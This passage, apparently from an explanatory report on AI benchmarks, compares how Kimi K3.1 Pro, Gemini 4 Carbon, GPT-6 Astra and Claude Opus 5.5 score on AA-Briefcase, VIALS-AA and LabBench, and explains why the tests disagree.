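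Kimi K3.1 Pro is a clearer case of disagreement between tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports scores on AA-Briefcase, a test of long business assignments that uses Elo ratings, as in chess. Kimi scored 1678 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1609, which implies that Kimi's work would win about 60% of direct comparisons with Gemini's. On VIALS-AA, however, Kimi finished 19 points behind Gemini.

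Kimi's inconsistency probably explains much of this. It lowers Kimi's score under pass^3, but a business report with one weak paragraph can still win a comparison. The tests also measure different skills, since AA-Briefcase scores include presentation and analysis. Gemini 4 Carbon's first place on laboratory images and lower place on business assignments roughly fit its record. It led the Intelligence Index at its release because of its results in reasoning, knowledge and science, but it did not lead in knowledge work.

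GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have similar scores on both VIALS-AA and LabBench, where they are 0.3 points apart. Opus took a median of 35 minutes per LabBench task, compared with 5 minutes for Astra.
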